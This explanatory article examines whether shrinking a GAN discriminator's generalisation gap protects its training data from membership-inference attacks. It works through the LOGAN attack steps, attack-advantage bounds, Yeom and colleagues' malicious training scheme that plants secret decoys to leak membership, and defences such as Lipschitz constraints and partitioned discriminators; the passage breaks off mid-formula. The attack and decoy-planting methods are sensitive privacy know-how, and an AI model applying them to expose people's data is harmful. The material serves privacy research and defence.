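# Generalisation gaps and membership inference: does closing a GAN discriminator's train-test gap protect its training data, and what else can?

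## What are a membership-inference attack and a generalisation gap?

A membership-inference attack uses a trained machine-learning model or its outputs to guess whether a particular record was in the model's training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Revealing that a record is a member can be harmful in itself. If a hospital trains a model only on scans of people with a certain eye disease, anyone who can show that a person's scan was a member learns that the person has the disease. Researchers also run these attacks to test their own models. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) describes membership inference as a common measure of whether a generative model leaks. It also treats a successful attack as evidence of linkability, one of three risks that a data holder has to minimise before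 data can count as anonymous under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce synthetic records, such as images, that resemble a set of real ones. One half of a GAN, the discriminator, tends to give higher scores to records in its training set than to other real records. Researchers call this difference a generalisation gap, and an attacker can exploit it. According to Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, most earlier defences aim to shrink this gap.

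### How a discriminator comes to favour its training data

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a contest between two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a vector of random noise z into a synthetic record G(z), for instance a picture of a face. The discriminator, D, takes any record x and returns a score D(x) between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that x is real and not generated. Their analogy is a team of counterfeiters (the generator) against the police (the discriminator). Training looks for a solution to

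min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real records and the second over noise. The first term rises as D gives real records scores closer to 1, and the second rises as D gives generated records scores closer to 0. The training procedure alternates between the networks: one or more updates of D to raise the sum, then an update of G to lower it. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

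D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the probability densities of real and generated records at x. If the generator matches the real data perfectly, this equals 1/2 everywhere, and the discriminator can no longer separate the two.

Real records appear only in the first term of the objective, which does not involve G. The training data therefore affects the discriminator's parameters directly, but affects the generator only through gradients that pass through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be a statistical advantage, because the procedure never copies pieces of the input straight into the generator. Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) rely on the same fact in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, where they train GANs with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record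 can affect the result. They add protective noise only to the discriminator's training, because no other step uses real data directly. Information can still reach the generator through the gradients, but the discriminator is the obvious place for an attacker to look first.

The formula for D* assumes an average over the whole population of real records. In practice the average is over a finite training set, so the objective doesn't reward a high score on real records outside that set. A large enough network can push D(x) towards 1 on each training record and towards 0 almost everywhere else. An unseen photograph of a real face looks much like what a good generator produces, so it gets a low score too. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that optimising D to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit, that is, fit the particular examples instead of the population.

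Later experiments show a gap opening between the discriminator's scores for training data and for unseen real data. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained the image GAN StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of face photographs. The scores for real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart, and image quality began to get worse sooner when the training set was smaller. Validation images, which are real but not used in training, scored increasingly like generated ones. Shateri and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Early on, the discriminator scored all real digits high and generated ones low. By epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it scored training, unseen and generated digits about alike. After several hundred epochs, the training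 digits scored high again, while the unseen digits scored like generated ones.

### The gap as a number

The generalisation gap measures that last separation:

gap = E[φ(D(train))] − E[φ(D(held-out))]

Held-out records are real records from the same source that the developer kept out of training. A positive gap means higher scores on the training data. *Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) calls φ the measuring function. φ(x) = log x matches the objective of the original GAN, and φ(x) = x matches that of the Wasserstein GAN, a later variant.

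A figure for the gap means little unless we know how it was measured. Suppose a discriminator gives every training record 0.9 and every held-out record 0.6. The gap is 0.30 with φ(x) = x and about 0.41 with φ(x) = log x (natural logarithm). If the held-out scores instead fall from 0.02 to 0.01 while the training scores stay the same, the first gap widens by 0.01 and the second by 0.69, because the logarithm magnifies differences among low scores. Karras and colleagues use another measure, computed from the discriminator's raw outputs, which divides the training-minus-validation difference by the training-minus-generated difference. The result is 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when validation images score, on average, exactly like generated ones.

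Outside GANs, the measure is usually accuracy or loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction). *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines generalisation error as the average loss on fresh data minus the average loss on training data, so here too a positive number means the model does better on its training set. All these versions compare two averages, whereas an attacker can see the scores of individual records.

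### How to measure an attacker

Yeom and colleagues define success through a game:

1. A referee draws a training set of n records from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The referee flips a fair coin. On one side the referee picks a random record from the training set, and on the other a fresh record from the population.
3. The attacker receives the record, access to the model, the number n and knowledge of the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

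Membership advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1. Equivalently, it is the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attacker calls members) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members that the attacker calls members). Random guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. An attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. The highest advantage an attacker can get from a record's score alone is the total variation distance between the score distributions of members and non-members, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

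An attacker with white-box access to the model has its parameters, which for a GAN include the discriminator's. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, typically synthetic records from the generator. Producing synthetic data takes only the generator, so a developer can keep the discriminator private. Sebag and colleagues use "black-box" more broadly, for an attack that doesn't need the model's parameters but does use the discriminator's raw score for each record. Someone who receives only synthetic images could not get those scores.

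Advantage is averaged over everyone, so it can hide the cases that matter most. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, illustrate this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for each user. The two attacks have the same average accuracy, but only A is dangerous to anybody. The paper also reports a real case, in which an attack on an image classifier labelled low-loss records as members. It was 60% accurate on an even mix of members and non-members, but only 48% accurate among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.

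They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, say 0.1% or less. This is the share of members an attacker can find while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. *ImpMIA* (2025), which presents a newer attack on classifiers, describes this as the primary measure in recent work. It also compares two attacks whose overall performance across all thresholds was about equal, but one found many more members at very low false-positive rates.

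### The LOGAN attack

The first membership-inference attack on generative models came from Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*. They imagined that a GAN's parameters had leaked in a data breach, or that a developer had shipped the model on mobile devices. The attacker has a pool of candidate records, suspects that the training set is among them, and knows its size, n. The white-box attack then goes as follows:

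1. Copy the discriminator from the target model.
2. Run every candidate through it and note the score.
3. Sort the candidates from highest score to lowest.
4. Call the top n members and the rest non-members.

The attacker trains nothing. Only the order of the scores counts, and their size plays no part.

In the black-box version, the attacker has no discriminator to copy and so trains a substitute. The attacker collects many samples from the target's generator, trains a new GAN with those samples as the real data, and uses the new discriminator in steps 2 to 4. If the target has overfitted, its samples should carry traces of the training records, and the substitute discriminator should score those records higher. In principle, this works against any generative model, including those without a discriminator.

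The "accuracy" that Hayes and colleagues report is the share of the n records named by the attack that are members. Since the attack names exactly as many records as there are members, this is also the share of members it finds, or the true-positive rate. When members make up 10% of the pool, naming records at random scores 10%, not the 50% one might expect.

Take a figure from Shateri and colleagues, who ran this attack on a GAN with a mildly overfitted discriminator and measured an accuracy of 31.91%. Picture a pool of 10,000 digits with 1,000 members. The attack names 1,000 digits, of which 319 are members and 681 are not. The true-positive rate is 0.319. The false-positive rate is 681 out of 9,000, or 0.076. The advantage is the difference, about 0.24. In general, for accuracy a and a share π of members in the pool,

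advantage = (a − π) / (1 − π)

So the result is well above guessing, although it looks worse than a coin toss. But a false-positive rate of 7.6% is about 76 times the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues suggest, and we can't tell from an advantage of 0.24 whether the attacker could name even one member with confidence.

The table shows the formula applied to the main LOGAN results. The target models were DCGAN, a GAN made of convolutional networks; DCGAN+VAE, which combines DCGAN with an autoencoder (a network that compresses records and reconstructs them); and BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder. Each model was trained on a random 10% of either Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs, or CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures of objects.

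| Target and data | White-box accuracy | Advantage | Black-box accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 100% | 1.00 | 40% | 0.33 |
| DCGAN+VAE, faces | 100% | 1.00 | 38% | 0.31 |
| BEGAN, faces | 62% | 0.58 | not run | – |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1.00 | 37% | 0.30 |
| DCGAN+VAE, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.78 | 20% | 0.11 |
| BEGAN, CIFAR-10 | 19% | 0.10 | not run | – |

Accuracy grew with training time, as expected if the attack exploits overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the attack on DCGAN+VAE stayed between 10% and 20% until about epoch 250, then rose to 80% by epoch 400. In a separate run, the training set contained only the ten most photographed people, about 12% of the face collection. The white-box attack on DCGAN then rose from 80% at epoch 100 to 98% at epoch 400, compared with 60% for BEGAN, and the black-box attack reached 63%. The black-box attack was much more accurate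 with side information. When the attacker knew 30% of both the training and the test records, accuracy on the random subsets rose to 60% for faces and 58% for CIFAR-10. On retina scans, where guessing gives about 20%, the white-box attack reached 95%, and the black-box attack reached 22% without side information and 81% with it.

BEGAN made good images and leaked much less than the other two models, which Hayes and colleagues take as evidence that generalisation and privacy go together. The evidence is a little circular, though, because they infer that BEGAN did not overfit on CIFAR-10 from the attack's low accuracy. BEGAN also has a different loss function and discriminator design from the other two, and either could explain the lower leakage.

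Hayes and colleagues also tried some defences. Dropout, which switches off random connections during training to limit overfitting, cut the white-box attack's margin over guessing from 89% to 70% on the ten-person set and from 52% to 23% on a set of 500 people, but it slowed training considerably. Weight normalisation, which rescales the network's weights, barely helped. Differential privacy at its strictest setting made the attack no better than guessing, but the images were very poor at any setting the researchers considered acceptably private.

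The perfect scores in these older results are a poor guide to GANs in general, because the training sets were small (1,323 faces, 6,000 CIFAR-10 images) and the models went over them hundreds of times. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025) re-ran the white-box attack on MuseGAN, a music-generating GAN, and it did about as well as guessing. With half the tracks as members, accuracy was about 50%. With a tenth as members, and ten times as many training rounds to encourage overfitting, accuracy averaged 11%.

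At one of their checkpoints, the attack's accuracy in the LOGAN sense was 12.1% and its false-positive rate was 9.9%, which converts to an advantage of about 0.02. Ordinary accuracy, which also counts correctly rejected non-members, was 82.3%, but calling every track a non-member would have scored about 90%. Chow and colleagues suggest that limited computing power may have kept the model from overfitting much, or that symbolic music is too repetitive for members to stand out.

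Sebag and colleagues attacked an undefended GAN trained on MNIST. They first trained 20 reference models on similar data to learn how members and non-members tend to score. The attack correctly identified 88% of members but also misclassified 39% of non-members as members, giving it an intermediate advantage of 0.49.

Many defences target the gap because a discriminator that overfits ranks its training records highest, and the LOGAN attack takes the top-ranked records to be members. But the GAN behind the 31.91% figure had a gap of only 0.03. Yeom and colleagues proved, using a tampered training algorithm, that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference. Shateri and colleagues claim that an attacker's accuracy can fall while the gap stays the same. It is therefore unclear whether the gap is the cause that a defence has to remove or one symptom among several.

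## What does a gap prove about an attacker's success?

If a discriminator scores its training data higher than unseen data, at least one attack must work, and the size of the gap sets a minimum for how well the best attack does. A small gap proves much less, because other attacks may do far better than that minimum. Both points follow from short calculations that start with a theorem by Yeom and colleagues.

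### Turning a gap into an attack

If a model's loss on any record lies between 0 and some maximum B, an attacker can find the loss ℓ on a given record and answer "non-member" with probability ℓ/B and "member" otherwise. The lower the loss, the more likely the attacker is to answer "member".

Averaged over non-members, the chance of the answer "non-member" is the average loss on fresh data divided by B. Averaged over members, it is the average training loss divided by B. The membership advantage is the difference between these chances:

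advantage = (average loss on fresh data − average loss on training data) / B

Yeom and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the advantage equals the generalisation error divided by B. For a classifier, we can count each wrong prediction as a loss of 1 and each right one as 0. B is then 1, and the advantage equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. If a classifier is right on 95% of its training data and 80% of new data, an attacker can get an advantage of 0.15 just by calling every correctly classified record a member.

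A discriminator's score already lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use it directly as the probability of answering "member". The true-positive rate is then the average score of members, and the false-positive rate is the average score of non-members:

advantage = E[D(x) | member] − E[D(x) | non-member]

The right-hand side is the generalisation gap in raw scores, with φ(x) = x. If the discriminator averages 0.9 on training data and 0.6 on held-out data, the attack has an advantage of 0.30. The attacker needs no threshold, reference models or knowledge of what scores are normal. If the gap is negative, the attacker swaps the answers and gets an advantage equal to the gap's absolute value.

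This attack is useful because the best attack must be at least as good. Nobody would choose to toss coins in practice, because doing so throws information away.

### The best attack on the scores

Suppose, for simplicity, that a discriminator gives only three different scores:

| Score | Share of members | Share of non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 50% |

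Members' scores average 0.59 and non-members' 0.41, so the coin-tossing attack has an advantage of 0.18. An attacker who answers "member" only when the score is 0.8 has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 20%, which gives an advantage of 0.30, the largest possible with these scores.

To see why, note that any fixed rule amounts to a set T of scores that the attacker treats as signs of membership. Write P(T) for the share of members whose score is in T, and Q(T) for the share of non-members. P(T) is the true-positive rate and Q(T) the false-positive rate, so the advantage is P(T) − Q(T). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest value this difference can take:

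TV(P, Q) = max over T of [P(T) − Q(T)] = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

where p(s) and q(s) are the shares of members and non-members with score s. The attacker reaches the maximum by putting into T every score that is more common among members. Coin tosses don't help, because a randomised rule is a mixture of fixed rules and can't beat the best of them.

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, proved this for any signal an attacker might extract from a model, such as a loss, a full set of outputs or a gradient. Each ceiling applies only to a particular signal, so an attacker who learns more can do better. Suppose portraits score 0.9 as members and 0.6 as non-members, group photographs score 0.6 and 0.3, and the two kinds are equally common. An attacker who sees only the score can't tell a portrait outside the training set from a group photograph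 inside it, because both score 0.6, and the best possible advantage is 0.5. An attacker who also sees the picture can be right every time. The optimal attacker in *Parameters or Privacy* (2022) also takes the particular record into account, comparing how probable the model's output for that record is if it is a member with how probable it is if it is not.

The total variation distance for an attacker with access to the entire model is usually too hard to calculate. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) uses it as an upper limit on every attacker's advantage, but notes that there is no clear way to calculate it in general, and uses an approximation. The distance is much easier to calculate for a single column of discriminator scores. Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, sorted the scores of training and held-out images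 into bins and computed the distance between the two histograms. They did this for ordinary GANs, each trained on a random 10% of a dataset, and also ran the LOGAN attack. The table shows that attack's accuracy as an advantage, converted with the formula from the previous section.

| Dataset | LOGAN accuracy (guessing: 10%) | LOGAN advantage | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 46.7% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
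| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 52.7% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 72.4% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72.3% | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The LOGAN attack achieved between 70% and 93% of the possible advantage. Part of the shortfall probably arises because the attack labels exactly as many records "member" as there are members. When nine records in ten are non-members, an attacker who cares only about advantage would often label more. The distances are also estimates that depend on bin width. Wide bins hide differences between the distributions, and narrow bins with few records in each create differences by chance.

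### A floor under the best attack

The coin-tossing attack is one way of using the scores, so its advantage can't exceed the best one:

raw-score gap ≤ best advantage from the score = total variation distance

The gap is therefore a lower bound on the best attacker's advantage, so a limit on every attacker's advantage also limits the gap. For example, if no attacker can guess correctly more than 55% of the time in an even mix of members and non-members, no attacker has an advantage above 0.10, and the gap can't be above 0.10 either. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) derives a limit on all attacks from differential privacy, then uses it to bound generalisation error.

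The best attack can do much better than the lower bound that the gap gives. Suppose a discriminator gives every member a score of 0.5, and gives non-members 0 or 1 equally often. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap is zero. But an attacker who answers "member" exactly when the score is 0.5 is never wrong, so the advantage is 1.

The LOGAN attack would miss this. In a pool of 10,000 records with 1,000 members, about 4,500 non-members would score 1 and rank above every member. The attack would label 1,000 of these non-members as members, so its accuracy would be 0%, compared with 10% for guessing. A developer who checked only the gap and this attack would conclude that the model was safe.

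Suppose the discriminator gives only scores of 0 and 1, and averages 0.55 on members and 0.45 on non-members. Then 55% of members and 45% of non-members score 1. An attacker's best strategy is to answer "member" for every 1, which gives an advantage of 0.10, the same as the gap. Kulynych and colleagues prove a general version of this for classifiers. If an attacker learns only whether each prediction is right or wrong, the best possible advantage equals the accuracy gap. Closing the gap therefore removes the leak for such an attacker.

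This equality can fail even when the averages stay the same. If every member scores exactly 0.55 and every non-member exactly 0.45, the gap is still 0.10, but the attack is perfect. With a gap of 0.10, the best advantage can be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, depending on the shapes of the two distributions. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which the average loss is identical on training and test data, but a few people in the test data have much larger losses than the rest. They call a difference between the distributions of the signal a lack of distributional generalisation, and conclude that it is both necessary and sufficient for an attack on that signal to succeed.

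On real classifiers too, the best attack can do much better than the floor. In *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020) built an attack that uses only whether a prediction is correct, the model's training and test accuracy, and the share of records that are members. They proved that no attack limited to this information is more accurate. They then compared its expected precision (the share of records it calls members that really are members) with the published results of an attack that trains reference models and uses the target's full outputs. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the two were almost equal, at 51.5% and 51.7%. For a classifier that sorted shopping records into 100 groups, with 99.9% training accuracy and 65.9% test accuracy, the simple attack's precision was 60.3% and the other's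 was 93.5%, because the model's outputs held much information about membership that the accuracy gap didn't capture.

### Why a gap in log scores guarantees less

The original GAN's objective contains log D(x), so the gap in log scores is a natural one to report. However, the floor doesn't directly apply to this gap, because the coin-tossing attack turns a loss into a probability by dividing it by the maximum loss. −log D(x) has no maximum, since it grows without limit as D(x) approaches 0.

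A few extreme scores can then create a large gap that is almost useless to an attacker. Suppose every record scores 0.5, except for one non-member in 100, which scores e^−100 (about 4 × 10^−44). The gap in log scores is 0.99, but 99% of non-members have the same score as members, so the best advantage is 0.01. The gap in raw scores is 0.005, which is below the best advantage, as it must be.

One remedy is to keep all scores above some minimum c. The log scores then span a range of −log c, and dividing their gap by this range gives a valid lower bound on the attacker's advantage. For the discriminator that scores members at 0.9 and non-members at 0.6, the log-score gap is 0.41. With c = 0.01, the range is 4.61 and the guaranteed advantage is only 0.09, whereas the raw-score gap guarantees 0.30.

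Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, handle unbounded losses by assuming that extreme values are rare. If large losses become rare at least as fast as they would under a normal distribution with spread σ, and members and non-members are equally common, then some attack satisfies

advantage ≥ gap / (2R) − 2C, where C = exp(−R²/2σ²) · (1 + σ²/R²)

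R is a cut-off the analyst chooses, and C allows for what losses beyond R might contribute to the gap. Raising R shrinks C, but it also shrinks the first term. With σ = 1 and a gap of 1, the best cut-off is about 3.1, which guarantees an advantage of about 0.14. The paper has a similar result for losses with heavier, exponential tails. To apply either result to a discriminator, we would need to know how often it gives scores very close to 0. Without that, a gap in log scores proves only that some attack beats guessing, perhaps by a tiny margin.

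Total variation distance doesn't have this problem, because taking logarithms only relabels the scores and the attacker can separate members from non-members exactly as well as before. Anyone who has the individual scores can estimate this distance, or can at least report the raw-score gap too.

### When only the spread differs

The model's error on a record can give membership away even when errors average zero in both groups. Theorem 3 of Yeom and colleagues deals with a regression model, one that predicts a number, such as the right dose of a drug. The error is the true value minus the prediction. They assume that errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ_S for members and a larger σ_D for non-members. An attacker who knows both values answers "member" when the error is small enough to be more probable for a member. With r = σ_D/σ_S, the advantage is

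erf(r·√(ln r / (r² − 1))) − erf(√(ln r / (r² − 1)))

where erf(z/√2) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies within z standard deviations of its mean.

If errors are twice as spread out on new data (r = 2), the attacker's cut-off is an error of 1.36 σ_S in either direction. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members fall inside it, which gives an advantage of about 0.32. At r = 1.1 the advantage is about 0.05, and at r = 5 it is about 0.65. An attacker who doesn't know σ_D can set the cut-off at σ_S, which developers often publish with a model, and still get an advantage of 0.30 when r = 2.

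The leakage here comes with overfitting, which Yeom and colleagues measure by the ratio r. The signed error averages zero for both members and non-members, so it shows no gap. But the squared error, the usual loss for regression, averages σ_S² on members and four times that on non-members when r = 2. The theorem shows that whether a gap is visible depends on what one averages. Similarly, a defender who made members and non-members agree on average score, but left one group more spread out, would see no gap in the average even though the two groups still differed.

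### A model that leaks by design

For leakage with almost no overfitting, Yeom and colleagues turn to sabotage. In Theorem 4, the attacker has supplied the training software and shares a secret key with it. The scheme works as follows:

1. For each training record x, the software uses the key to compute a decoy, which is a random-looking input F(x) with a random-looking label G(x).
2. It adds the decoys to the training set and trains the model in the usual way.
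3. To test a record later, the attacker computes the record's decoy, feeds F(x) to the model and checks whether the answer is G(x).

If the record was in the training set, the model has learned its decoy and gives the expected label. Otherwise, the label can match only by chance, which is less likely with several keys. With k keys and m-bit labels, the advantage is 1 − μ − 2^(−mk), where μ is the small chance that a fresh record is also in the training set. With three keys and ten equally likely labels, about one non-member in 1,000 would pass by chance.

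The model behaves almost the same on normal inputs. In the formal proof, it returns G(x) on decoys and the honest model's output on everything else. Its generalisation error exceeds the honest model's by at most k·n·B·2^(−d) + μ, where n is the number of training records and d is the number of bits in an input. Even a small image has thousands of bits, so the extra error is negligible.

The scheme also worked on image classifiers. Yeom and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three keys on samples of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 kinds of object). Once the networks were large enough, the advantage was at least 0.9 on all three datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. The larger networks had an accuracy gap below 0.02 on MNIST and at least 0.8 on CIFAR-100, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

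This refutes the claim that a model without a gap can't leak. It is weaker evidence about a developer who trains honestly and has no reason to add decoys. The experiment shows that a network can memorise around 26,000 decoys for 8,750 digits and still classify new digits well, but not that ordinary training uses this capacity in a way that exposes members. The model also has a gap on the decoys, where it does far better for members than for non-members, but a developer wouldn't know to measure it. The later journal version, *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, titles the section containing Theorem 4 "Malicious training algorithm", which describes its scope better than the original "Other sources of membership advantage".

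Del Grosso and colleagues give an example that needs no secret key. Their model returns exactly the right number for each training record and is off by about δ for any other record. The gap in average loss is δ, which can be arbitrarily small, but an attacker can always identify the training records by checking whether the loss is exactly zero. They add that neural networks can approximate any reasonable function, so this behaviour could arise in practice.

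I find this less worrying than it sounds.

The gap is tiny only because every loss in the example is tiny. The largest possible loss, B, is less than 2δ, so the gap divided by B is more than one half, and Theorem 2 already guarantees an advantage above 0.5. A network can represent such a function, but training would still have to produce it.

Experiments without sabotage give better evidence about ordinary training. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers that performed about equally well on training and test data. On MNIST, they found 16 images, out of 20,000, whose membership they could infer with 93% precision in 74% of the models. Those 16 images are exposed, but they make up less than 0.1% of the data and would barely change an attacker's average advantage.

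*Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* also covers adversarial training, which developers have good reason to use because it makes a classifier resistant to small, deliberate changes to its inputs. This training tends to push the model's decision boundaries away from the training records. An attacker who estimated a record's distance from the nearest boundary could predict membership with up to 90% accuracy on one set of images. The risk was greater than the ordinary accuracy gap suggested, although the models also overfit in another sense, as they were often much more robust on training data than on new data.

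So honest training can leak more than the usual gap suggests, either for a few unusual records or through a signal that the gap doesn't measure. But none of this evidence shows an honestly trained model that reveals the membership of nearly all its training records while every natural measure of overfitting stays close to zero.

### What "sufficient but not necessary" means

Yeom and colleagues describe overfitting as sufficient but not necessary for membership inference. "Sufficient" means that if a bounded measure is better on training data than on new data, some attack has an advantage of at least the gap divided by the measure's range. For a raw score between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.02 guarantees only that some attack is right at least 51% of the time on an even mix of training and new data.

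A gap doesn't guarantee that an attacker can identify any member with confidence. The discriminator in the earlier example gives a score of 1 to 55% of members and 45% of non-members. An attacker who may wrongly accuse only 0.1% of non-members can identify only 0.12% of members. If instead 10% of members scored 1 and everyone else scored 0, the gap and the best advantage would still be 0.10, but the attacker could identify 10% of members without any mistakes.

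An attack can succeed, even perfectly, when the gap is zero. Success always requires the observed signal to be distributed differently for members and non-members, but the two averages can be the same.

A defence that leaves the gap unchanged may reduce an attacker's advantage, but it cannot bring the best attack on the scores below the gap. The GAN that Shateri and colleagues attacked had a gap of 0.03, while the LOGAN attack had an advantage of about 0.24. If the 0.03 is a difference in raw scores, such a defence could in principle remove most of that advantage. With a gap of 0.30, the best attack would keep an advantage of at least 0.30. A particular attack might do worse, but the attacker could then guess "member" with a probability equal to each record's score, which gives an advantage of 0.30.

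## Do GANs with smaller gaps leak less?

In most published experiments, GANs with smaller gaps leak less. Researchers have tried to shrink the gap by making the discriminator smoother or by splitting the training data between several discriminators, and both methods usually make attacks less successful. But each method also changes much besides the gap, and the gap and the attack's success rate sometimes change by very different amounts.

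### Smoother discriminators

Wu and colleagues began with an intuition from Yeom and colleagues that generalising well and protecting individuals both require a network to learn the features of a population instead of memorising its members. A model with a smaller gap should therefore reveal less about individuals. Wu and colleagues proved that differential privacy limits the gap, then ran experiments to see whether GANs with smaller gaps also resist attacks.

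They shrank the gap with Lipschitz constraints, which limit how fast a discriminator's output can change as its input changes. Under such a constraint, a discriminator can't easily give 0.95 to a training photograph and 0.1 to one that looks almost the same. They tried three techniques:

- Weight clipping forces every weight to stay between −0.01 and 0.01.
- Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can stretch its input only by a limited factor.
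- A gradient penalty adds a cost to the training objective when the output changes too steeply.

Every model was a DCGAN with the same architecture, trained for 400 epochs. One dataset was Labeled Faces in the Wild, with a random half of the photographs as members. The other was a set of small image patches of breast tumours, with 22,383 members and 14,157 non-members. The attacker has the discriminator and calls a record a member if the discriminator scores it above a threshold. Wu and colleagues summarise success over all thresholds by the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They compute the gap from the difference between training and test losses.

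| Objective and constraint | Faces: gap | Faces: AUC | Tumours: gap | Tumours: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, none | 0.581 | 0.729 | 0.138 | 0.531 |
| Original GAN, weight clipping | 0.113 | 0.501 | 0.053 | 0.502 |
| Original GAN, spectral normalisation | 0.106 | 0.506 | 0.124 | 0.508 |
| Wasserstein, weight clipping | 0.042 | 0.512 | 0.045 | 0.513 |
| Wasserstein, spectral normalisation | 0.017 | 0.505 | 0.013 | 0.507 |
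| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 0.031 | 0.503 | 0.017 | 0.504 |

Training failed for the original objective with a gradient penalty and for the Wasserstein objective with no constraint.

On faces, spectral normalisation cut the gap from 0.581 to 0.106 and the AUC from 0.729 to 0.506. A weaker black-box attack followed the same pattern. If no threshold gives a membership advantage above J, the AUC can't exceed 1/2 + J − J²/2, so an AUC of 0.729 means that some threshold has an advantage of at least 0.26. For an AUC of 0.506, this lower bound is less than 0.01. Image quality didn't seem to suffer. The Inception score, an automatic measure of quality and variety, was 3.07 without spectral normalisation and 3.10 with it, although Wu and colleagues think this measure suits faces badly.

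### Where the pattern breaks down

The tumour patches fit the theory less well. Spectral normalisation narrowed the gap by only a tenth, from 0.138 to 0.124, yet the AUC fell from 0.531 to 0.508, removing about three quarters of the attack's margin over guessing. Weight clipping cut the gap much further, to 0.053, but the AUC was almost the same, at 0.502. There was little leakage to begin with, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the patches look so alike that no single one has much effect on the model.

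The evidence from faces is also weaker than it looks, because the whole association between gap and leakage comes from one unconstrained model. Among the five constrained models, the gap ranges from 0.017 to 0.113, but the AUC stays between 0.501 and 0.512, and the model with the largest gap has the lowest AUC. With 13,233 photographs, chance moves an AUC by about 0.005, so we can't reliably rank these five models by how much they leak.

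Wu and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.0004 for the original GAN without constraints and 0.0002 for the other models. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. Updates twice as large over the same 400 epochs might have led to more memorisation, so some of the apparent effect of the constraints might be due to the lower learning rate. Training the unconstrained GAN at 0.0002 would settle this.

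We also can't compare gaps between the two objectives. The original GAN's gap is in log scores and the Wasserstein GAN's is in raw outputs, so 0.106 and 0.017 are on different scales. Even with a single objective, a constraint can shrink the gap just by squeezing all the scores together. Suppose a discriminator gives members 0.9 and non-members 0.6, and a developer divides every score by 100. The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.003, but members still rank above non-members, so the attack works just as well. Squeezing can't fully explain the result on faces, because squeezing alone would have left the AUC at 0.729. But because squeezing can shrink the gap, how far the gap falls is a poor guide to how much the constraint helps.

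An AUC near 0.5 is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In the earlier example where members all score 0.5 and non-members score 0 or 1, the AUC is 0.5 even though a perfect attack exists. Wu and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the attack's precision with the share of members it finds. On faces, it fell from 0.565 to 0.482 with spectral normalisation. But an attacker who called every photograph a member would get 0.667, so neither figure is a useful measure of leakage. The experiment shows that Lipschitz constraints (perhaps with some help from slower training) defeated an attack that treats high scores as a sign of membership, but not that they made the scores of members and non-members alike.

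### Splitting the training data

In *PAR-GAN*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed a GAN with one generator and several discriminators, each trained on a separate partition of the training data. The generator has to fool all the discriminators at once. If it copies a smudge from a digit in the first partition, the other discriminators may score the copy as fake because they were not trained on a real digit with that smudge. The generator should therefore learn what the partitions have in common. Chen and colleagues aimed to reduce the generalisation gap by having the generator approximate a mixture of all the partitions.

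PrivGAN, the design of Mukherjee and colleagues, gives every partition its own generator as well as its own discriminator. It also adds a built-in adversary, the privacy discriminator, which looks at a synthetic image and guesses which generator made it. The generators learn to make it guess wrong. With N partitions, training looks for a solution to

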